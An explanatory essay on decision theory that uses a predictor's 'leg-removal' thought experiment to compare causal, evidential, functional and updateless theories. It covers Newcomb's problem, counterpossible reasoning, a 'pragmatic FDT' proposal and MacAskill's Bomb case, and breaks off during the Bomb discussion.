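# Can It Be Rational to Harm Yourself Because a Predictor Rewards It?

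## The leg-removal case and the theories it tests

Decision theory is the study of how to choose well when the results of a choice depend partly on things the chooser does not know or cannot control. *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013) defines its normative branch as the study of what an ideal, perfectly rational agent would choose. Philosophers test theories of rational choice against invented cases. Many of the best-known involve a predictor, a being that forecasts with known accuracy what someone will do and acts on the forecast before they do it.

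The leg-removal case belongs to this family. A predictor has given a large benefit only to people it expected to cut off their own legs later. Someone who has received the benefit must now decide whether to cut them off, knowing that she will get nothing more for doing so.

The obvious answer is that she should keep her legs, but functional decision theory (FDT), a worked-out theory of rational choice, appears to recommend cutting them off. At least some of its defenders knowingly accept this result. They argue that people disposed to cut do better on the whole than people who are not.

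### Two versions of the case

The case comes from a blogger who writes as omnizoid and as Bentham's Bulldog. An opponent, Heighn, gives the clearest statement of its first version in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*. In this version, a being can predict almost perfectly whether people will cut off their legs once they exist, and it creates only those it predicts will do so. Existing with legs is better than existing without them, which is better than not existing.

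The being benefits its creatures by creating them, even if they go on to cut off their legs, because a life without legs is better than no life. But a creature who is already alive makes herself worse off by cutting them off, because a life with legs is better still.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) gives a second version of the case, with waking from sleep in place of creation. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. The predictor simulates you and guesses, with 99.9% accuracy, whether you will painfully cut off your leg for no benefit thirty years after waking. If it expects you to do so, it wakes you, which is very good for you, and you live an ordinary life for thirty years before making the choice. Otherwise, it leaves you asleep.

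The sleep version is the better test, I would expect most philosophers to say, because it avoids a side issue.

 

Someone who never exists is not there to be worse off, whereas a sleeper who never wakes is an actual person who suffers a loss. Whether existing can be better for a person than never existing is a separate dispute.

Both versions give the predictor a small error rate, which the case needs. If the predictor were flawless, nobody who was going to keep her leg would wake up to make the choice, and a critic could fairly ask whether the case leaves her any choice. At 99.9% accuracy, about one guess in a thousand is wrong, so a few people who will keep their legs wake up anyway and get the best possible outcome.

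### How it differs from ordinary sacrifice

People sometimes have excellent reasons to accept an injury or a loss. A climber whose arm is pinned under a boulder may cut it off to get free. A living donor gives up a kidney so that someone else can come off dialysis. Someone who keeps an expensive promise protects her reputation, and perhaps owes it to the person she promised.

The woman in the leg-removal case has no reason of this kind. She promised nothing, the predictor cannot take back the benefit that has already arrived, and the cutting does no further good for her or anyone else. The words "for no benefit" also exclude indirect benefits, such as a reward from a second predictor looking for people who follow through, or the neighbours' admiration. With such benefits, the cutting could be rational under almost any theory.

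Bentham's Bulldog reports that some defenders of FDT call those words loaded. They claim there is a benefit, because a person is better off if her decision algorithm is disposed to produce the act. He replies that when she has to act, she already knows the act will bring no good. The two sides agree on the causal facts but disagree about whether the link between how she decides now and what the predictor did thirty years ago gives her a reason to cut.

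### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists measure how much of what an agent wants she gets from an outcome, and they call the units utility. The word carries no commitment to utilitarianism, the moral theory; it covers whatever the agent happens to be after. When she is unsure what will happen, she can work out an act's expected utility:

expected utility of an act = the sum, over all possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome if she does the act) × (utility of the outcome)

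A ticket with a one-in-four chance of 100 units, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 25. The difficulty is that "if she does the act" can be read in several ways. These readings rarely lead to different choices in everyday cases, but they do in Newcomb's problem.

There are two boxes, A and B. B holds $1,000. The agent may take A alone, or she may take both. An hour ago a very accurate predictor guessed which she would do. If it expected her to take A alone, it put $2,000 in A; if it expected her to take both, it left A empty. In the standard form of the problem box A is opaque, so she has to choose without seeing what is in it. (These are the sums Bentham's Bulldog uses. Nothing hangs on the exact amounts, provided that the prize in A is large enough.)

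**Causal decision theory (CDT)** holds that she should choose the act she can expect to cause the best results. Nothing she does now can change what is in A. If *q* is the probability that A is full, taking A alone is worth 2,000 × *q* dollars, and taking both is worth 2,000 × *q* + 1,000 dollars. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so a follower of CDT takes both.

According to **evidential decision theory (EDT)**, she should choose the act with the best expected results, given all she knows and supposing she performs it. Her choice is evidence about the prediction. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way people choose. If she takes A alone, she can expect 0.99 × $2,000, or $1,980. If she takes both, she can expect $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,000, or $1,020. A follower of EDT therefore takes A alone, and with these prizes she would do so for any predictor right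 more than 75% of the time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out **functional decision theory (FDT)** in the preprint *Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality*, revised in May 2018. They hold that the agent should choose the output that would be best if her decision procedure gave it wherever that procedure runs. *EDT and the Ostrich*, a philosophy paper, explains that functional decision theorists think of such procedures as abstract objects, like computer programs, which exist outside any one mind. Two pocket calculators that multiply 7 by 8 both show 56 because they compute the same function, not because one display causes the other. Defenders of FDT call this relation subjunctive dependence and think it can hold between an agent and a predictor's simulation of her.

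A follower of FDT therefore needs to know how the predictor works. If it runs her decision procedure, the procedure's output determines her choice and, nearly always, the prediction, so she takes only A. If it instead checks whether she once had a professor who took both boxes, because students tend to choose as their teachers do, she takes both, since her procedure doesn't affect who taught her. In the opaque problem, FDT can thus give the same answer as EDT or CDT depending on how the predictor works, which neither of those theories treats as decisive in itself.

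In a version with transparent boxes, the agent sees $2,000 in A and $1,000 in B. CDT and EDT now agree that she should take both boxes. Since she can already see what A contains, her choice gives her no evidence about it, and EDT no longer recommends taking only A. FDT still recommends taking only A and leaving the $1,000 she can see in B, because the people who find A full are those whose decision procedure has them take only A when they see it full. Bentham's Bulldog grants that followers of FDT generally leave this problem richer than anyone else.

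The leg-removal case closely resembles the transparent problem. Being awake corresponds to the full box, and the leg corresponds to the $1,000 left behind. The leg-removal case is harsher in two ways. First, the agent has to injure herself, whereas in Newcomb's problem she only gives up some extra money. Second, someone who fails the predictor's test in the transparent problem still gets to choose, with A empty and $1,000 available in B, but in the leg-removal case she stays asleep or never exists. As a result, nearly everyone who faces the choice will remove her leg.

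In both cases, the predictor must also forecast what people would do in a situation that many of them will never reach. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a 2026 reply to Bentham's Bulldog, uses the term "counterfactual predictor" only for beings that can do this, and contrasts them with predictors that only need to know what will actually happen, as in the opaque problem.

### Where the case came from

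The idea that someone might owe their existence to a prediction about a later sacrifice predates the leg-removal case. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it, and he then published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which includes a case called Procreation. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he values existing, even miserably, and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would quite possibly not exist, so FDT recommends having them. The leg-removal case keeps this structure but replaces the father with a predictor, which avoids the awkward requirement that the father followed one particular theory.

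In August 2023 omnizoid published *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*, a long attack that included FDT among its targets. He argued against FDT using Procreation, a blackmail case, and Bomb. In Bomb, which comes from William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, FDT appears to recommend burning to death to save $100. After readers objected that the blackmail case relied on absurdly large numbers, omnizoid offered a simpler case in the comments, about a demon that is likely to create people who will cut off their legs.

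Omnizoid and Heighn then debated FDT on LessWrong, a discussion site where the theory has many supporters. Heighn posted on 4, 14 and 18 September 2023, and omnizoid's two replies came between those posts. Heighn's first post, *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, defended FDT on the older cases. The leg-removal case first appeared in a full post in omnizoid's answer, *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*. He described an agent with "a very high probability of creating people" who will cut off their legs, which left unclear whether the agent creates them *because* they will. Heighn resolved this ambiguity in three points on 14 September, and omnizoid confirmed that this was the case he had meant.

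Heighn then accepted that "FDT'ers would indeed cut off their legs: otherwise they wouldn't exist." Heighn explained that the decision procedure runs twice, once in the person and once, earlier, in the predictor's head, and that if the earlier run outputs "keep the legs", the predictor never makes her. omnizoid, in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, answered that people only make decisions after they exist, and that by then no choice of theirs carries any risk of not existing. Heighn's last post, *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #5*, appealed to subjunctive dependence as the whole point of FDT, and neither writer had changed position.

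One of Heighn's complaints does seem to have influenced the 2026 sleep version. Commenting on omnizoid's first reply, Heighn objected that the original description never specified subjunctive dependence, without which FDT has no reason to recommend the cutting. In the sleep version, the predictor simulates the sleeper, which comes close to specifying that dependence.

### Three answers

The dispute has produced three answers to the question whether the woman should cut.

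1. Cutting is rational, because the procedure that leads her to cut is the one that got her the benefit.
2. Cutting is irrational, and a theory that recommends it is mistaken about rationality.
3. Cutting is irrational even though the disposition to cut pays, so rationality has limits as an ideal.

Heighn gives the first answer. omnizoid combines the other two, which are compatible. He thinks FDT is wrong about what it is rational to do, but he grants that people disposed to cut do better. He argues that when someone rewards irrationality in advance, it can be worth being the kind of person who acts irrationally, even though the act is still irrational when the time comes.

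A critic of FDT could reject that last step. She could argue that rationality doesn't guarantee good outcomes, and that a predictor who rewards leg-cutters shows no more about the limits of rationality than a burglar who robs only careful savers shows about the limits of thrift. Others will find this harder to accept when the rational never wake up and the irrational get thirty good years. The problem doesn't arise for Heighn, who thinks that settling which kind of person it is best to be also settles how to act.

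## What each theory recommends, and how definite its advice is

If we assign utilities to the outcomes, the dispute over the leg-removal case is about which of two sums the woman should act on. Suppose a life with legs has a utility of 100, a life without legs has a utility of 60, and never waking or never existing has a utility of 0.

Suppose the predictor is right 99.9% of the time, both about people whose policy is to cut and about people whose policy is to keep their legs. Judged before the predictor acts, the policy of cutting is better by almost 60 units. Someone with that policy wakes with probability 0.999 and ends up with 60, so its expected value is 0.999 × 60 = 59.94. Someone whose policy is to keep her legs wakes only if the predictor is wrong, so the expected value of that policy is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1.

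The other sum, the ex post one, applies when she chooses, by which time she is awake and knows it. Cutting leaves her with 60 and keeping leaves her with 100. The predictor's accuracy isn't part of this sum, so a more accurate predictor wouldn't change it.

### When the policy of cutting pays

The ex ante advantage doesn't depend on a near-perfect predictor. With the same values, a much poorer one still favours people who cut:

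| Predictor's accuracy | Policy of cutting | Policy of keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 59.94 | 0.1 |
| 70% | 42 | 30 |
| 62.5% | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 55% | 33 | 45 |

The general condition takes only a little algebra. Write *V* for the value of a life with legs and *c* for the cost of losing them. Let *a* be the probability that the predictor creates (or wakes) someone who will cut, and *b* the probability that it creates (or wakes) someone who won't. The policy of cutting is worth *a*(*V* − *c*) and the policy of keeping is worth *bV*. Cutting is the better policy when *a*(*V* − *c*) > *bV*, and dividing both sides by *aV* turns this into

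*c*/*V* < 1 − *b*/*a*

The left side is the share of her life's value that the injury destroys. The right side measures how well the predictor tells the two kinds of people apart. If it wakes both kinds equally often, *b*/*a* is 1 and no injury is worth accepting. If it never wakes a keeper, *b*/*a* is 0 and any injury is worth accepting, as long as the life that remains is better than not waking. For a predictor that is 70% accurate, the limit is 1 − 0.3/0.7, or about 57% of her life's value.

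One of omnizoid's early statements of the case, in his 2023 comments, omits a value the formula needs. The demon there has a 70% chance of creating people who will cut off their legs, which gives *a* but not *b*. If the demon also has a 70% chance of creating people who won't cut, it isn't selecting for anything, and FDT gives no reason to cut. With the values used here, the two policies tie when *b* is 0.42, and cutting wins only below that. Omnizoid presumably had a low *b* in mind, since the case has no point otherwise.

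The result also depends on valuing non-existence at 0. The formula uses the difference in value between waking and not waking, so if not waking is worth *N* instead of 0, the condition becomes *c*/(*V* − *N*) < 1 − *b*/*a*. In the creation version, *N* is the disputed value of never having existed, and the ex ante sum can't be calculated without it. When a commenter pressed omnizoid on this, he answered that he meant a preference ordering on which it is very good for you to be alive, which stipulates a number. In the sleep version, zero is easier to defend because *N* is only what an unbroken sleep is worth to the sleeper.

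In the sleep version, the same wound also destroys a smaller share of her waking life than it would on the first morning, because she has thirty good years before the cutting. *V* includes those years, while *c* covers only the years after the cutting.

### Four verdicts

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the three main theories as rules for choosing an act *a* after making an observation *x*. With U for utility and E for expected value, the quantity to maximise is:

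- EDT: E(U | observation = *x*, act = *a*)
- CDT: E(U | do(act = *a*), observation = *x*)
- FDT: E(U | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

The upright bar means "given". The operator *do*, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable directly and lets the change affect only the things that depend on that variable. *P* is the agent's probabilities, and *G* is a diagram of what depends on what.

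For the woman, *x* is the fact that she is awake and the time for cutting has come. This fact is to the right of the bar in the rules for both EDT and CDT, so both theories take it as given before they compare her options. A follower of EDT expects 60 given that she is awake and cuts, and 100 given that she is awake and keeps her legs. Her choice may still be evidence about what the predictor foresaw, but that no longer matters to her, because the forecast has already had all its effects. A follower of CDT gets the same two figures because cutting now doesn't affect what happened thirty years ago, so both keep their legs.

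In the rule for FDT, *x* appears only as an input to the function. A follower of FDT asks what would happen if her decision procedure, given that input, returned "cut", without conditioning on the fact that she is awake. The predictor's simulation would also have returned "cut" and she would almost certainly have woken, so the expected value is 0.999 × 60 = 59.94. For "keep" it is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. These are the ex ante figures, and the first is higher, so she cuts.

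Yudkowsky and Soares work through the same contrast for the transparent Newcomb problem, with $1,000,000 in one box, $1,000 in the other and a 99% accurate predictor. Carl, who follows CDT, and Eve, who follows EDT, see both boxes full and compare $1,001,000 for taking both with $1,000,000 for taking one. Fiona, who follows FDT, compares about $990,010 for taking one with $11,000 for taking both, assuming that she would take both if the million were missing. When she considers taking both, she imagines that the million-dollar box is probably empty, even though she can see the money in it. The leg-removal case is simpler because a sleeper has no choice to make, so Fiona needs no assumption about what she would do on the other branch.

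Bentham's Bulldog defines a fourth theory, **updateless EDT**, in a footnote. It recommends the act that, at the start of time, you would have expected to leave you best off. Like EDT, it treats choices as evidence, but it never revises its ranking of acts after observations. On the starting probabilities, being someone who cuts goes with a 99.9% chance of waking, so updateless EDT also gives 59.94 for cutting against 0.1 for not cutting, and recommends cutting.

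In most of life, an updateless theory recommends using your evidence just as anyone else would. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, by MacAskill, raises the worry that such a theory would ignore evidence. Suppose I start out thinking that I prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then taste both and find that I prefer hummus. A theory that goes by starting probabilities might seem to recommend avocado anyway. Abram Demski, a researcher who works on theories of this family, replied in the comments that it would not. Such a theory ranks whole policies, and "take whichever you turn out to like" beats "take avocado regardless" even by the starting probabilities. The best policy departs from ordinary use of evidence only where someone, such as a predictor, has responded to the policy itself.

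The four verdicts show that taking only one box in the opaque Newcomb problem doesn't commit anyone to cutting. Ordinary EDT recommends taking one box but not cutting. In the 2023 comments, omnizoid gave "maybe" 35% to the view that taking one box is right and "maybe" 95% to the view that you shouldn't cut off your legs. Those figures add up to 130%, so if they are coherent, he has to put at least 30% on both views being true. He was also 80% confident that the opposite view about the legs is crazy, in the sense that someone who thought about it for years without much bias would almost certainly give it up. He said he was far less sure of CDT than he was that FDT is wrong, because he had some credence in EDT.

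### Supposing a false piece of mathematics

The figure of 59.94 for FDT depends on the assumption that if the woman's procedure had a different output, so would the predictor's simulation, and that nothing else important would change. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that FDT justifies this assumption or any other like it. He objects that the theory recommends nothing as its defenders have left it, and that it recommends cutting if they fill in the details the way they intend. The two objections are consistent, but they call for different replies, and a repair that answers the first makes the second harder to answer.

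The trouble begins with the claim that a decision procedure is a mathematical function, because a function's output for a given input could not have been different. If the woman's procedure outputs "cut", then supposing that it outputs "keep" is like supposing that 2 + 2 = 5. Philosophers call a supposition of something impossible *counterpossible*. A follower of FDT has to make at least one such supposition to compare two options.

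Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to work out what would change if the function's output did, and they call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Their equation assumes that the agent already has the diagram *G*, which shows those changes. Pearl has explained how to work out a causal diagram from observation and experiment, but no one has done the same for diagrams like *G*. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

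They offer a partial defence. Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. A follower of FDT also doesn't need a general theory, only answers to questions such as "How would this predictor's forecast differ if my procedure had another output?", and people are fairly good at those. The comparison with mathematics is strongest while she is still deliberating and doesn't know what her procedure will output. It is weaker for Fiona, who is almost certain that she takes one box and still has to evaluate the alternative.

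Schwarz has three worries about these suppositions. The first is that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. If the woman's procedure necessarily outputs "cut", then from the supposition that it outputs "keep" we can derive both that the predictor left her asleep and that it woke her, so we can't use such derivations to rank her options.

His second worry is that someone who makes the false supposition will have degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, because she presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which logically rules the supposition out. This matters for the FDT paper's claim that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce also applies to FDT. The theorem derives expected-utility reasoning from simpler principles of preference, and it assumes that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

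The third worry is that a supposition about a function covers every case in which anyone uses it, not just one act at one place and time. If FDT had recommended keeping the legs, it might also have recommended taking both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem. In that case, the woman's calculation should include the money that followers of FDT everywhere would have lost, and she might end up cutting off her leg because of what they earn in a different problem.

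Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares don't use an ordinary supposition instead: "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act in this problem." Agents of both kinds are possible, so the agent never has to suppose something impossible. That looks like an improvement, but it leaves open how to get from the supposition to the probability of waking. If the agent asks how likely she is to wake given that she is that kind of agent, she is following updateless EDT, which has consequences that defenders of FDT don't want.

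Others have tried to say more precisely what it would mean for the function to have a different output. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a blog post, lists several readings of the supposition that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Addition might behave normally except for those two numbers, the numeral "1048" might refer to something else, or the laws of logic might differ. The same readings are available for FDT, and they lead to different worlds. The post then suggests, with open doubts about whether it will work, that the first of Schwarz's worries could be useful. If anything is provable in the worlds where FDT has an output it doesn't have, an agent could find those "contaminated" worlds and discard them, leaving the act that FDT does recommend. This seems to assume what it needs to establish, because FDT's recommendation is supposed to come from comparing options, and this method discards every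 option except the recommended one.

*Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) takes a more promising approach by defining FDT as a search through all possible policy programs, given a computable model of the environment, for the one that ends with the most utility. In the leg-removal case, the environment would be a program with a slot for the agent's policy. It runs the policy once as the simulation and, if the simulated person cuts, runs it again as the waking woman. The result is about 60 with "cut" in the slot and about 0 with "keep". Both runs are possible, so nobody has to suppose that a false mathematical statement is true. But someone must first write the environment program and decide that the predictor's simulation and the woman's choice both use the same slot.

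Demski is less troubled by the vagueness. In a comment on MacAskill's critique, he wrote that FDT was meant as an umbrella term for a group of related theories, and was vague partly by design. He thinks updateless decision theory (UDT), an older member of the group, has a clear standard, at least for problems with one player. UDT chooses the policy with the highest expected utility by the starting probabilities. He adds that a decision problem should come with a "construction", a definite way in which agents get into the situation described. The sleep version has one, because it describes how the predictor decides whom to wake. Given that construction, UDT's standard is the ex ante sum at the start of this section, so at least in this case, the FDT family includes a theory that definitely recommends cutting.

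### When two processes run the same algorithm

Someone who accepts the supposition still has to know where else her procedure runs, and MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that behaves just like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the minus sign has its usual meaning abroad, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then displays its negative, so the two machines run different algorithms. If the sign marks a positive number there, they run the same algorithm in different notation. The foreign calculator's wiring is the same in both cases. MacAskill concludes that which algorithm a physical process runs depends on how someone interprets its inputs and outputs, and that the choice of interpretation is arbitrary.

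If he is right, whether the predictor ran the woman's procedure also depends on interpretation. FDT recommends cutting on one interpretation and keeping on another.

The natural reply is to offer a theory of physical computation that settles which processes run which algorithms. A reader commenting on the post by Bentham's Bulldog says that, on the philosopher David Chalmers's approach, the two calculators run one algorithm with different labels. MacAskill anticipates this type of reply and observes that almost all such theories allow a single process to run very many algorithms, because there are many ways to match physical states with computational ones. Some part of the US economy might happen to match the woman's decision procedure. If so, the economy would also be different if her procedure had a different output, and she would have to take that into account when deciding about her leg.

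Bentham's Bulldog also argues that FDT gives no advice, even in Newcomb's problem, unless the predictor's simulation of you is exact. A predictor's model will usually differ from you in some respects, as your brother does, and he thinks there is no possible answer to whether the model's output would change if yours did.

This matters for his own example, because the simulation in the sleep version is 99.9% accurate and he doesn't say where the errors come from. They might come from the model, which could be a slightly simplified version of each sleeper. In that case his objection applies, and he can't be certain that FDT recommends cutting in the case he uses against it. But the simulation could instead be an exact copy, including every detail of what she will see and remember in thirty years, with the errors coming from a faulty relay between the computer and the alarm. The accuracy would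 be the same, but the doubt about near-copies would no longer arise. Anyone who thinks cutting is crazy would find it just as crazy here, so FDT's vagueness can't be what makes the verdict look wrong.

Another of his puzzles about sameness involves someone psychologically identical to you until the two of you play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Your double defects. It seems that you should defect too. But if you defect, you are both running the same algorithm, so you should cooperate, and if you cooperate, you are running different algorithms, so you should defect. To keep the case possible, he stipulates that your choice isn't based on your double's, and asks what you have most objective reason to do. A defender of FDT could fairly answer that the theory is about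 what to do given what you know, and you don't know what your double did.

### Prediction and mere correlation

Defenders of FDT also need to distinguish predictions, which depend on an agent's procedure, from correlations, which don't. The *smoking lesion*, an imaginary case in which smoking is harmless, illustrates why. A lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them fatal lung cancer 99% of the time; people without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. In the usual account, a follower of EDT refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Followers of CDT and FDT smoke because refusing wouldn't remove a lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares think the example is badly confused, because in a population of EDT followers nobody would smoke and the correlation would vanish. They advise philosophers to drop the example, but they still need the distinction it illustrates.

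Bentham's Bulldog shows how hard it is to distinguish FDT from updateless EDT. Suppose FDT meant choosing the output that would lead you to expect the most utility if you learned that your procedure produced it. Now imagine a predictor that fills the boxes after checking for a gene correlated with taking both. Learning that your procedure favours one box would make you more confident that you lack the gene, so this rule recommends taking one box. But defenders of FDT want to take both boxes here because the choice doesn't affect the gene, so the rule describes updateless EDT instead of the theory they defend.

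He then tries counting only the effects on other algorithms. A lesion isn't an algorithm, so this gives the right answer about smoking. But the lesion could instead work through an algorithm that checks whether you have it and, if you do, damages your health and makes you more likely to smoke. The revised rule then recommends not smoking, though adding an algorithm surely shouldn't change the answer. A defender could reply that the other algorithm matters only if it depends on *your procedure's output*, and the lesion-checker doesn't. This is the right reply, but it brings her back to the question of where the diagram *G* comes from.

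All four theories can be told apart in a version of the leg-removal case where the predictor reads genes and wakes only sleepers who carry a gene correlated with cutting off the leg. In the opaque Newcomb columns, A is the box that may hold the large prize.

| Theory | Opaque Newcomb, simulator | Opaque Newcomb, gene-reader | Leg removal, simulator | Leg removal, gene-reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
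| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | keep | keep |
| EDT | A alone | A alone | keep | keep |
| FDT | A alone | both boxes | cut | keep |
| Updateless EDT | A alone | A alone | cut | cut |

Defenders of FDT consider it a strength that the theory's advice depends on how the predictor makes its prediction. If the prediction is based on a gene that a woman already has or lacks, they agree with everyone else that she would be injuring herself for nothing by cutting off her leg.

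MacAskill counts it as a weakness of FDT that its advice depends on how the predictor works. Most ways of predicting people don't involve anything like running their decision procedure. A predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, or how you chose last time. It might paint the $1,000 box your favourite colour, knowing that you'll find it hard to leave behind. On the natural reading of FDT, these are mere correlations, so the theory recommends taking both boxes. He thinks this makes FDT much less appealing, since the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

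His other reason is that the line between prediction and correlation isn't sharp, so FDT's advice must change somewhere for no good reason. If a physical process both inclines people to take one box and puts money in that box, with no predictor involved, FDT recommends taking both boxes. If another agent instead looks at the process, sees that it will make you take one box, and puts the money there by hand, FDT presumably recommends taking one. We can imagine a series of agents between these two cases, each understanding less of what it is doing than the last, and the advice must switch somewhere in the series. One could also make the process itself gradually more complicated until it amounts to a predictor, and a tiny physical change would again reverse FDT's advice.

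Every theory that weighs costs and benefits has points where its verdict switches, so a switch alone can't be the whole objection. In the table of accuracies above, the better policy changes at 62.5%, which is unsurprising because the values of the two policies approach each other smoothly and cross there. MacAskill's series is troubling because the value FDT assigns to cutting seems to jump. The predictor's whole accuracy counts in favour of cutting on one side of the line, and none of it does on the other. A defender of FDT could smooth the jump by letting dependence come in degrees, or by admitting uncertainty about whether it holds.

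### Pragmatic FDT

A July 2026 reply to Bentham's Bulldog takes the second option. It proposes a version of the theory, **pragmatic FDT**, that doesn't rely on an account of impossible worlds or of when two algorithms are the same. The agent looks for a workable match between her own decision process and some process in the world, and acts on that match if doing so leads to a better outcome. She does this in four steps.

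1. She works out what CDT recommends and how much utility she can expect from it. This is her baseline.
2. She searches for parts of the world that probably match her own decision process, up to a relabelling of inputs and outputs.
3. For each match, she finds the best input-output mapping, meaning the best rule for turning situations into choices, on the assumption that adopting it also sets the matching process. She weights the result by the probability that the match is real. If it isn't, the world behaves as the baseline calculation assumed.
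4. If the best mapping beats the baseline, the match is *exploitable* and she acts on it. If she finds several, she acts on the best. If she finds none, she follows CDT.

Under the relabelling in step 2, the two calculators match because adding or removing a minus sign turns one into the other, whatever the sign means abroad. The requirement in step 4 addresses the economy. Some part of the economy may resemble your brain under a strange enough labelling scheme, but nobody has shown how anyone could learn of such a match or gain by acting on it.

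The reply bases the search on the ordinary ways people tell that two processes do the same job. An exact copy or a faithful simulation is the easiest case. Identical code on different machines is next, followed by different programs for the same task, such as two methods of sorting a list. A match may cover only the part that matters, as when two negotiators respond in the same way to a low offer but have little else in common. If an agent can't see inside a process, she can feed it many inputs and look for one where its output differs from hers. If a predictor claims a good record, she can check the record and run randomised trials to see whether the predictor tracks decisions or only something correlated with them, such as a gene.

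Pragmatic FDT then gives the answers that defenders of FDT want in the standard cases. It recommends taking one box when the predictor simulates the agent. It recommends taking both when the predictor reads a gene, because no test would show the gene changing with the decision. It also recommends smoking in the lesion case.

The definition doesn't specify whether the agent calculates expected utility from her starting probabilities or from what she knows once awake, and the advice in the leg-removal case depends on which she uses. If she starts from the fact that she is awake, cutting is worth 60 and keeping 100 whatever the simulation did, no match is exploitable, and she keeps her legs. The reply's treatment of Bomb suggests that she should use her starting probabilities instead, because it judges a policy over all the cases the predictor might have produced, including those that never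 happened.

On that reading, the steps give a definite answer. Let *r* be the probability that the predictor's process matches her own, and suppose that if it doesn't, she had an even chance of waking whatever her policy. Keeping is the baseline, worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. Cutting is worth 59.94 if the match is real and 0.5 × 60 = 30 if it isn't, or 59.94*r* + 30(1 − *r*) overall. That exceeds 50 once *r* passes about 0.67. The value of cutting now rises steadily with her confidence in the match, without the sudden jump MacAskill describes.

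However, comparing with the baseline overvalues keeping, because it assigns keeping a value of 50 even if the match is real, when a keeper would almost certainly have stayed asleep. If she compared the two policies on equal terms, keeping would be worth 0.1*r* + 50(1 − *r*), and cutting would be better once *r* passed about 0.25. Between those two figures, pragmatic FDT as defined recommends keeping her legs, even though cutting is the better policy by her own probabilities. The reply doesn't discuss this problem, which a small change to step 4 would fix.

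The reply accepts the critics' objections to FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares stated it, namely that it relies on impossible suppositions and an undefined notion of sameness, but regards these as faults in how the theory was formulated. It also accepts the charge of discontinuity and goes further than MacAskill, arguing that the advice may change back and forth several times as predictors grow more sophisticated, because whether a match is exploitable depends on the details. It accepts too that some predictors could defeat the method, such as one that rewards an agent for adopting her second-best mapping.

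Pragmatic FDT's largest concession is that its advice now depends on what the agent can find out and what she can do. Two women may face the same predictor and get different advice. One has studied the predictor's records and is confident that it simulates people, so pragmatic FDT recommends that she cut off her legs. The other has no way to tell whether it uses a simulation or a gene test, so the method falls back on CDT and recommends that she keep them. Pragmatic FDT also can't recommend a policy that the agent is unable to carry out, so it can't recommend cutting to a woman who knows she would drop the saw.

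## Whether certainty about the outcome settles the choice

The obvious objection to cutting comes down to a short argument:

1. The woman is certain that she is awake.
2. She is certain that cutting off her leg will harm her and do nothing for anything else she cares about.
3. An agent who is certain of the state of the world and of every payoff should take the act with the highest payoff.
4. Therefore, she should keep her leg.

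The argument is valid, so a defender of FDT has to reject one of its premises. Some deny that she can be certain she is awake, because she might be the predictor's simulation. The harm is harder to deny, since the case stipulates it. The remaining premise is the general principle about certainty, which MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* proposes that, on any plausible decision theory, someone who is certain what each act will get her should choose the act with the best outcome. Expected utility is a way of coping with uncertainty, so someone who has none doesn't need it. Bentham's Bulldog relies on the same principle, and adds that it doesn't matter how rarely such a situation comes up.

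One might object that nobody is ever completely certain of a fact about the world. MacAskill replies that an agent is already certain of whatever she counts as evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would support the same conclusion. Near-certainty is enough in the leg-removal case. If the woman assigns a 1% probability to her waking still somehow depending on her choice, then with the utilities used so far (100 for a life with legs, 60 for a life without, 0 for never waking), keeping her legs has an expected utility of 99 and cutting them off has an expected utility of 60.

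### Bomb

MacAskill's test case is Bomb. An agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a live bomb. If she takes Left, the bomb will go off and she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to see which box the agent would choose. The predictor put a bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right, and no bomb there if she expected the agent to take Left. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She also wrote a note explaining that she had predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left.

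The agent is the last person in the universe. She has a happy life, and she knows she will never meet another agent or face another choice that anyone has predicted. These details rule out reputation and future dealings as reasons for taking Left.

CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends Left because, if the agent's procedure had output "Left", the simulation would have too, and she would almost certainly have found Left empty and kept her money.

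The ex ante sum favours FDT by a huge margin. Let *D* be the number of dollars that would be as bad to lose as dying in the fire. Someone whose policy is to take Left meets a bomb with probability 10⁻²⁴, so her expected loss is 10⁻²⁴ × *D*. Someone whose policy is to take Right loses $100. Left is the better policy if

10⁻²⁴ × *D* < 100, or *D* < 10²⁶

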